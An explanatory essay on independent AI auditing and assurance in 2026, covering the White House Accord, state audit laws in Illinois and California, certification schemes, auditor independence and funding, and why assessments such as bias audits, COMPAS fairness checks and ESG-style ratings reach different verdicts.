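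Rules from financial auditing would help a little. In other fields, regulators worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, an AI auditor would find it hard to stay under that limit without plenty of other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI.

Many people who understand these models well enough to audit them used to work for the developers and still own shares. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but letting other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. This seems a sensible compromise while experts are scarce, though a specialist with a large shareholding could still influence the result.

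### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it might break into other computer systems.
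2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place, all by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

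The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. More importantly, the companies will write those standards themselves, at least at first, much as they set their own limits under AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001.

The Accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence, how the auditor should test or whether anyone must publish the results. The layers are still worth having, since the board committee gives an auditor someone to report to besides the managers who want to release the model. The third layer's value will depend on contracts that the public may never see.

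### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than the federal government with SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A draft federal bill would also require third-party audits, but it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

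California has so far regulated AI auditors instead of requiring audits. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a register of auditors who check whether companies' AI controls comply with state law. From 2029 only registered auditors may do this work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past year. Each report must describe its limitations.

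The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state will designate IVOs for their expertise in assessing AI risks and can suspend or remove them. Each IVO must report annually to the state on its methods and funding. It may redact sensitive details but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

No developer has to hire an IVO. The main legal incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early draft, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The final version gives developers less reason to take part, but it also limits the damage from a carelessly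 issued certificate.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days later, moved the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the register. In it, he also asked officials to study whether large developers should have IVOs permanently on site.

The resulting report came out in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, it recommends compulsory state standards and continuing assessment by licensed IVOs, which would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. It also suggests considering a system in which state officials, not the companies, choose the auditor. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. If it did, auditors would depend much less on the companies than they do under the White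 House Accord.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

Some companies are acting ahead of legislation. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as handling a customer's refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies agents against it and also sells insurance for them.

Schellman, the firm that gave Anthropic its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 in February (Schellman, 2026). AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence, writes detailed reports and guides clients through certification. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, using thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on the yearly audits behind a management system certificate, though an agent can change a lot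 in three months.

This division of work lets each firm do what it knows best. But AIUC both runs the tests and issues the certificate, so the testing isn't independent of the certificate. For example, a software company might hire AIUC to test its refund agent, receive AIUC's certificate and then buy AIUC's insurance.

The insurance could make AIUC stricter. If AIUC certifies a refund agent that gives away a client's money, it has to pay for any loss the policy covers. A certifier that sells only certificates doesn't have this incentive. But the incentive applies only to losses the policy covers, up to the policy's limit. An insurer has much less reason to look for harm that strangers can't trace to the agent, or for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the insurer could ever pay.

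### The case for licensed verification organisations

The idea for California's IVOs comes largely from two proposals. Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published one in 2023. The other comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the California bill. Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised on the state's November report.

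In both proposals, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. It then licenses private organisations to work out how to test for those outcomes. Developers choose one of these organisations, and certification gives them some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that certifies dangerous systems can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the organisations can also penalise developers.

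The main argument for this arrangement is that governments are too slow to write good technical tests. A law that named particular tests in 2024 would have been obsolete by 2026. Competing private verifiers could update their methods every month and hire specialists at salaries governments rarely pay, while elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics.

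Keller Scholl replies in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the same arrangement failed in finance. Before the crash of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency wouldn't give a bundle the top grade, the bank could take it to another agency that would. The agencies had government approval, much as IVOs would. They gave top grades to securities that didn't deserve them, and the penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

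Fines don't solve this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI verifier will lose a client worth $1 million a year if it is strict, but will keep the client for ten years and earn $10 million if it is lenient. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000. If the lenient verifier has a one-in-five chance of a fine that size, its expected penalty is about $150,000, far less than the $10 million it earns.

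Scholl adds that someone who buys an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier if the main risks fall on other people. People who buy a building, by contrast, usually want strict fire rules because they would be inside during a fire.

Supporters can answer that losing a licence is much worse than a fine. If the verifier earns $20 million a year, a one-in-five chance of losing five years' revenue costs it $20 million on average, which is more than it gained by being lenient. But the threat only works if the verifier believes it could lose its licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and there may be even fewer competent AI auditors.

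A more direct solution is for the state to assign auditors to developers, as California's experts suggest considering, so that developers can't shop around. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. This seems too pessimistic, because auditors could still compete to be thorough. The state could give every auditor the same model with several planted faults, and assign more work to those that find the most.

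Without IVOs, people would often have only the developer's word. Even a fairly lenient outsider might catch something that insiders missed. But a weak audit can do harm if it makes people less cautious or protects a careless company in court. Scholl's objection therefore seems strong against a system in which developers choose and pay their auditors and get legal protection in return, but much weaker if the state assigns the auditors and a certificate has little legal weight.

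### How big the evaluators are

None of these schemes will work without enough auditors. The American government's own evaluator, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. At $1 million each, ten AAL-2 audits would use up its annual budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the evaluator's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million.

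The center has problems besides money. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that it had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The center has since stopped publishing its reports, and in November it had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the center more money. A government evaluator can come under political pressure even though it doesn't need AI companies' fees.

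AVERI is smaller still. When AVERI launched, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff. Its donors include AIUC, which sells the kind of assessment that AVERI promotes, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become a regular auditor.

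The six signatories of the White House Accord could easily afford an AAL-2 audit each, but they may have more trouble finding six qualified teams with no ties to them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, says that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

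### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also depend on what a company's staff are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

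The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the problem, as explained to him, was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, an outsider would have to see what the researchers sent and which rules OpenAI applied.

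Whoever is right, the dispute may make staff at AI companies more careful about what they tell evaluators. That would especially hurt AAL-2 audits, because interviews are one of the main ways to find out whether a company follows its written procedures. A contract could help by stating in advance what employees may tell the auditor and letting them speak without a manager present. California's experts also want to extend the state's existing protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

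## Why two frameworks can verify the same system and support different conclusions

Assessors of an AI system often check different things, so better access and stricter independence rules wouldn't make them all agree. Even a single assessor can reach different verdicts about one product. For example, BSI launched three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026, and a product could do well under one and badly under another.

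### BSI's three schemes

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them as follows:

| Scheme | What BSI assesses | Against what | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric conformity | A high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies faces at a distance or infers emotions | The EU AI Act | A certificate for the technical documentation and an attestation about the quality management system |
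| Language-model performance | A finished application, such as a chatbot, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards | Measures such as correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity | A report on results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| Product risk management | How well a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust |

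Suppose a company sells call-centre software that infers callers' moods from their voices and uses a language model to summarise each call. BSI might find that the documentation for the mood detector meets the AI Act's requirements, and also that one summary in ten contains a factual error. Both findings can be correct, but a buyer who mainly wants reliable summaries needs the second.

The schemes also differ in how their results can be used. Until a member state designates BSI as a notified body, the biometric scheme is a pilot that helps a company prepare for the assessment the law requires but can't replace it. A hurried customer could easily miss this, because BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* offers "Accredited CE certification for high-risk biometric AI systems". The accreditation covers BSI's competence but doesn't give it the legal power to do the assessment.

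BSI also advertises its language-model scheme as proving more than the test can establish. *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* invites customers to "Prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted", but the service tests an application against a defined set of criteria. An application could meet all of them and still leak customer data to an attacker if the criteria didn't cover resistance to attacks.

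A certificate from the risk management scheme, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, doesn't show that the risks are small. A surgical robot whose maker manages risk very well could still be more dangerous than a playlist generator whose maker manages it carelessly.

### Six sources of difference

Most differences between verdicts come from the object, the requirement, the evidence or the assessor. Anyone comparing two verdicts should also look at the pass mark and at the date and version. Take a tool that screens CVs for employers:

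1. **Object.** One assessor examines the screening tool, while another examines the company that sells it.
2. **Requirement.** One checks whether the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, and another checks whether it invites men and women at similar rates. Requirements can differ even when the objects are alike, as with ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286.
3. **Evidence.** One runs the tool on this year's applications, and another reads the seller's test report. The depth of the work matters too, which is why auditors grade their assurance levels.
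4. **Pass mark.** Both find that women's invitation rate is 75% of men's, but one requires 80% and the other 70%.
5. **Date and version.** One tested the tool in March, and the seller retrained it in June.
6. **Assessor.** Two people apply the same requirement to the same evidence, but one is more careful, more skilled or simply stricter.

### A CV screener with five assessments

Suppose the CV screener turns each CV into numbers, such as months of experience and months since the last job, and recommends inviting or rejecting the applicant. The vendor trained it on recruiters' past decisions. The vendor pays for five competent assessments of the current version, version 4.

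For 940 of 1,000 sample CVs, a verifier proves that changing the listed lengths of jobs and gaps by up to three months never changes the recommendation. An outside engineer reviews the development records and finds that the vendor followed its written procedure, including keeping the test CVs out of the training data. A certifier issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the vendor's management system.

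A tester then runs the tool on 2,000 new CVs, half from men and half from women, that experienced recruiters have already judged. The tool's decisions match the recruiters' on 1,840 CVs, or 92%.

The bias auditor uses the same 2,000 CVs. The tool invites 300 of the 1,000 men and 225 of the 1,000 women, so the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.75.

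| Assessment | What the buyer may conclude | What the buyer may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness proof | For 940 of 1,000 sample CVs, changes of up to three months don't alter the recommendation | Trivial differences between CVs never decide who gets an interview |
| Process review | The vendor followed its development procedure for version 4 | Version 4 has no serious faults |
| Accuracy test | Version 4 agreed with experienced recruiters on 92% of 2,000 new CVs | The tool picks the best candidate 92% of the time |
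| Management-system certificate | The vendor's management system met ISO/IEC 42001 within the certificate's scope | An independent body has certified the tool |
| Bias audit | Version 4 invited women at 75% of the rate for men among these applicants | The tool has been through a bias audit, so it is fair |

The five results are quite consistent. Suppose the recruiters had also chosen 300 of the men and 225 of the women. The tool learned from decisions like these, so it reproduced the recruiters' preferences, which raises its score on a test of agreement with recruiters. The process review couldn't reveal the problem because the staff followed the procedure, which required training on recruiters' decisions. The proof covers changes of up to three months, but a parent who took a year's leave has a much longer gap.

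The accuracy test and the bias audit used the same version of the system and the same CVs. Only the requirement differed, and that was enough to make one result look excellent and the other bad.

A buyer can also read too much into a bad result. Under American regulators' four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.75 is a good reason to investigate the screener, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone has broken the law.

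An employer mainly worried about discrimination should give the bias audit far more weight than the other four assessments, and ideally repeat it on its own applicants. Someone worried that applicants could get an interview by rounding up a few dates would care more about the proof.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

The vendor might raise the screener's impact ratio by training it on better data than recruiters' opinions, such as how well people later did the job. But some requirements conflict, and better engineering can't fix that. The best-known case is COMPAS, a score American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

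In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with a different check, which found that similar shares of the black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

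Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that the results of both checks held up. COMPAS passed Northpointe's check, called predictive parity, at the high-risk cut-offs people proposed. It failed ProPublica's, called error rate balance, at every cut-off across the range. Four quantities explain why:

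- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

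FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the FPRs can't be equal. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
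| PPV | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| FNR | 200/500 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% |
| FPR | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, so a flag indicates the same risk in each. But someone in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterpart in group B.

The developer could lower group A's FPR to 17% while keeping its PPV at 60%, but only by flagging about 129 of its 500 reoffenders instead of 300. The score would then miss 74% of reoffenders in group A and 40% in group B. The two groups can have the same PPV and the same error rates only if their base rates are equal or the score never flags the wrong person.

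In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap. The imbalance remained when the cut-off for "high-risk" was raised to 7 out of 10, the score preferred by some critics who thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low.

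Which check matters more depends on what happens to people who get flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which they receive a longer sentence. If flagged people in the two invented groups get three years and everyone else gets one, non-reoffenders in group A will serve about five and a half months more on average than those in group B. That is a strong argument for ProPublica's check. If flagged people instead get a place on a training course, group A may be better off because it gets more places.

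The data could also make both checks misleading. Records count people as reoffending only if they are caught, so if police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high. Two assessors could then agree on every number and both be wrong about how the score treats people.

The same arithmetic applies to CV screening, with "would do the job well" in place of "reoffends" and "invited" in place of "flagged". The screener would invite 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. Its invitations would be equally reliable for both groups, but its impact ratio would be 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

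### New York City's bias audits

New York City law has used impact ratios since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer can't use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year and the employer has given the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit.

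The law has no pass mark, although early news reports presented it as making companies prove that their hiring software was free of bias. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance is that employers don't have to act on an audit's results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.75, or of 0.2, and still comply.

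The same employer could comply with Local Law 144 and still lose a discrimination case under state law. On 19 December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The employer would argue in its defence that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the purpose.

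Requirements also vary between states. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois has prohibited employers since January from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's new law takes effect in October 2027 and focuses on telling applicants about a tool. It doesn't require a bias audit, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing.

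Even within New York City, auditors have a lot of room to get different results. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to early November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. They also found that the ratios depend heavily on choices an ordinary reader wouldn't notice.

One choice is which data the audit uses. An employer may publish an audit that pools data from many employers and includes few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor may use test data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so it contained no information about how the tool treats real applicants.

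The choice of cut-off can also change the result. For tools that give each applicant a score, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top tenth. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, but the top tenth consists of 120 men and 80 women. The impact ratio is 0.92 at the median and 0.67 at the employer's cut-off.

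Missing information can matter even more. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 200 more people apply through the CV screener without stating their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far a group's result could move if all such people belonged to it:

- If all 200 are women and the screener rejects them all, the women's selection rate is 225/1,200, or 18.75%, and the impact ratio is 0.63.
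- If all 200 are women and the screener invites them all, the rate is 425/1,200, or 35.4%, and the ratio is 1.18.

For 70% of the published ratios, the lower end of this range fell below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. The range rests on a deliberately extreme assumption about the missing applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which still leaves many results that could change from a pass to a fail.

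Two public bodies also disagreed about whether employers had obeyed the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reviewed the same companies and in December 2025 reported at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives these figures. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits, also gives the figures of 32 companies and 17 potential problems.

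The two reviews examined the same object under the same law and used the same type of evidence, so their conclusions seem to differ mostly because of how diligent the reviewers were. The Comptroller found that the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although the department knew it lacked technical expertise.

Even so, comparing one with 17 probably exaggerates the disagreement. The 17 are potential violations, and a single company could account for several. They concern the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the companies posted the results properly, so some involve judgement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all 17 fully, but it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in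 part.

The two reviewers may also have read different documents. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address. If a company did this between the two reviews, both reviewers could have been right about what they saw.

Neither count shows how many employers break the law. The 32 companies had at least published an audit, which most employers hadn't. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Complaints haven't provided that information either. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department.

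### When only the assessor changes

Disagreement is easier to attribute to the assessors when other differences are removed. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) came close to removing them by giving three AI models the same instructions and the same 300 solutions to difficult science problems, and asking each to look for answers reached by shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% of the solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. All three agreed on only 22%.

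A developer who wanted a low figure could therefore have almost halved it by choosing a different auditor. The study's qualitative conclusions held even with the most lenient auditor. An auditor's general strictness matters less when the same auditor judges everything in a comparison, so one auditor's ranking may be more reliable than that auditor's absolute numbers.

Human experts can differ just as much. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the same AI responses about mental health. About 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts agreed least about whether a response kept to proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers, one of the main safety questions for such a product.

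The experts disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks and had different ideas of what an AI should do for someone in distress. Calling this a difference between assessors is a little misleading, because each expert was applying a different unwritten requirement. Adding more experts and taking a majority vote wouldn't settle the disagreement, since the result would mainly show which framework had more supporters on the panel.

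### A method from ESG ratings

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as emissions, working conditions and the make-up of the board. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

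Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** the agencies consider different attributes. For example, one includes lobbying and another doesn't.
- **Measurement:** the agencies measure the same attribute differently. One judges working conditions by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases over labour disputes.
- **Weight:** the agencies disagree about how much each attribute matters.

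To separate the effects of measurement, scope and weight, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a total, and their estimates closely reproduced the real ratings. Measurement accounted for 56% of the differences between ratings, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. A different set of categories and a later year of data gave similar results.

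Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if all six agencies agreed on what matters most. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scores well with an agency in one category tends to score well with the same agency in the others. AI assessors could have the same weakness, for instance if well-organised company records make them judge a product's test results more generously.

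The basic idea works for AI assessments that produce scores. Suppose one assessor gives the CV screener 90 for accuracy and 50 for fairness and averages them. Another gives it 90 for accuracy, 80 for fairness and 40 for security, and counts accuracy double. Someone comparing the two can start from the first assessor's total and change one thing at a time:

| Step | Total |
|---|---|
| First assessor's rating | 70 |
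| Use the second assessor's fairness score (measurement) | 85 |
| Add the security score (scope) | 70 |
| Count accuracy double (weight) | 75 |

The assessors are 30 points apart on fairness, but their totals are close, at 70 and 75, because the security score offsets the difference. (The size of each step depends somewhat on the order of the changes.) An employer worried about discrimination should ask how each assessor measured fairness before looking at the totals.

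Much of the ESG study doesn't carry over to AI. The method needs categories that different assessors share, and a robustness proof has almost nothing in common with a management-system certificate. Berg and colleagues note that if they had required identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope, because the agencies had no indicators in common. The same would be true of most comparisons between a proof and a certificate. The method also needs scores for many companies, while AI assessors often give a pass or a fail to a handful of products.

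It also does not cover two of the six sources of difference. ESG ratings have no pass mark, and Berg and colleagues compared ratings from the same year, whereas an AI product may change every month. They also gave a company a zero in any category for which an agency had no data. For AI, that would treat a screener that nobody has tested for security like one that failed a security test.

The two markets also differ in who pays. Investors pay for ESG ratings, so a company can't shop around for a generous agency. AI developers usually pay their own assessors and can decide which results to publish. Some of the disagreement among AI verdicts may therefore come from selection, and nobody can measure how much without seeing the unpublished verdicts. The 56%, 38% and 6% shares were measured for ESG agencies, and there is no reason to expect the same shares for AI.

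### Compatible verdicts and real contradictions

A reader can check whether two verdicts contradict each other by writing each one out in full, with its object, version, date, requirement, pass mark and evidence, and asking whether both could be true. "Version 4 agreed with recruiters on 92% of these CVs" and "Version 4 invited women at 75% of the rate for men" can both be true. So can "COMPAS satisfies predictive parity" and "COMPAS fails error rate balance". The conflict in the COMPAS dispute is between the two requirements. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can meet both, so someone has to choose between them.

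Test results are harder to classify because people use them to make predictions. Suppose a second auditor tests version 4 on another 1,000 men and 1,000 women and gets an impact ratio of 0.82, where the first got 0.75. The two ratios are compatible as reports about different samples, but they seem to conflict as predictions about next year's applicants because only 0.82 meets the four-fifths rule. However, the 95% margin of error around 0.75 runs from about 0.65 to 0.87. If the true ratio is 0.75, a second audit of this size has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding 0.8 or more. The difference may therefore be due to chance, and the auditors need to test more applicants to find out.

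Suppose the verifier has proved that changes of up to three months can't alter the recommendation for a particular CV, but the recommendation flips when a tester changes one job on that CV by two months. If both used version 4, the results contradict each other and there is a mistake somewhere. The verifier may have a bug, the installed tool may round numbers differently from the model in the proof, or the tester may have accidentally changed something else. If the CV was one of the 60 without a proof, there is no contradiction.

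The two reviews in New York probably include some real contradictions. For example, if both reviewers applied the same rule to the same facts and disagreed about whether an auditor was independent of the employer, they can't both be right. Finding any such contradictions would require someone to check each of the 17 potential violations, which the city declined to do in full.

Vendors have an interest in treating contradictions as harmless. After a bad audit, a vendor can nearly always say that the auditor measured something else or tested an old version. Sometimes this is true, but the vendor should have to show that the difference accounts for the result. If the vendor of the CV screener blames the 0.75 ratio on version 4, it can repeat the audit on version 5 with the same 2,000 CVs and publish the new ratio.

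## Attempts to make assurance results comparable

A buyer can fully compare two verdicts only if the assessors recorded what they did. Many assessors don't record this, or they use the same words for different things. Standards bodies and AI companies are working on both problems, but most of their remedies were still drafts or plans in late 2026.

### A common description of the system

Version 4 of the CV screener invited 300 of 1,000 men and 225 of 1,000 women. If an employer then has a recruiter read the rejected CVs, and the recruiter invites another 45 women and no more men, two auditors could both report on the "CV screening system" and get different impact ratios. An auditor who examines only the software gets 225/300, or 0.75, while one who counts the recruiter as part of the system gets 270/300, or 0.90.

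The proposed standard ISO/IEC 26741 would give assessors a common framework for describing the AI system they assess. According to the proposal, descriptions currently vary in structure, terminology and level of detail, which makes it harder to work out which requirements apply and to compare outcomes between assessors, schemes and countries. The standard would set the minimum contents of a description, including the system's boundaries, intended purpose and operating context. Developers, customers and independent bodies could all use it.

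For the CV screener, the boundary would show whether the assessed system includes the recruiter, so it would be clear what was assessed. If the description also gives a version number, it would help account for differences of date. The other sources of difference would remain, because the proposal doesn't change assessment procedures. The description would still be useful, because readers need to check that two pass marks apply to the same system before comparing them.

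The standard is probably years away. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 July 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and a project at that stage still has to go through several drafts.

### Rules for designing schemes

ISO/IEC 42007 gives guidance to people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067, the general standard on such schemes. ISO/IEC (2026) issued a draft in August and took comments until 3 November. DAkkS expects the finished standard in late 2027.

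ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (June 2024) is a much earlier draft, from before the project had formal approval. It is useful mainly for its drafting notes, which record an argument among experts about whether certifying a company's management system should count towards certifying its AI product.

The draft called the combination "joint certification". An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might sample a company's records to see whether its engineers check new training data for differences between men and women. Under joint certification, the product's assessor would also look closely at how that control worked for the product in question. The notes record four views:

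- Supporters thought the strongest basis for trust was a certificate for the AI system together with one for the organisation behind it.
- Others considered the new label unnecessary, because many established product schemes already assess the maker's management system. The drafters replied that some of those schemes may simply check that the maker has a certificate, whereas joint certification would examine the controls themselves.
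- A third group opposed relying on management systems at all. A company sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and these may fall short of what other people would accept. This group wanted assessors to concentrate on the product.
- A fourth group thought the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given the EU's AI Act and the standards the EU had requested for it. A scheme designer might need to build on something else.

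The third group is right about today's product, because good company management doesn't make up for a screener that invites too few women. But the first group has a point about next month's version, which no product test has covered yet. A sensible scheme would therefore accept the management system as evidence about how the company handles updates, but never as a substitute for testing the product.

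The early draft didn't quite ensure this. It let a scheme's designer set different depths of technical evaluation, and consider a company's management system when setting them. A certified company might then get a lighter product test, which the third group feared.

The public summary of the later draft, on ISO/IEC's project page, doesn't show how the committee settled the argument. It gives the same scope as in 2024 and mentions neither joint certification nor ISO/IEC 42001. The 26741 proposal gives one clue about the later text. It describes ISO/IEC 42007 as overall guidance that doesn't define how to describe the system under assessment, although the 2024 draft listed many things to identify, down to the system's inputs and outputs.

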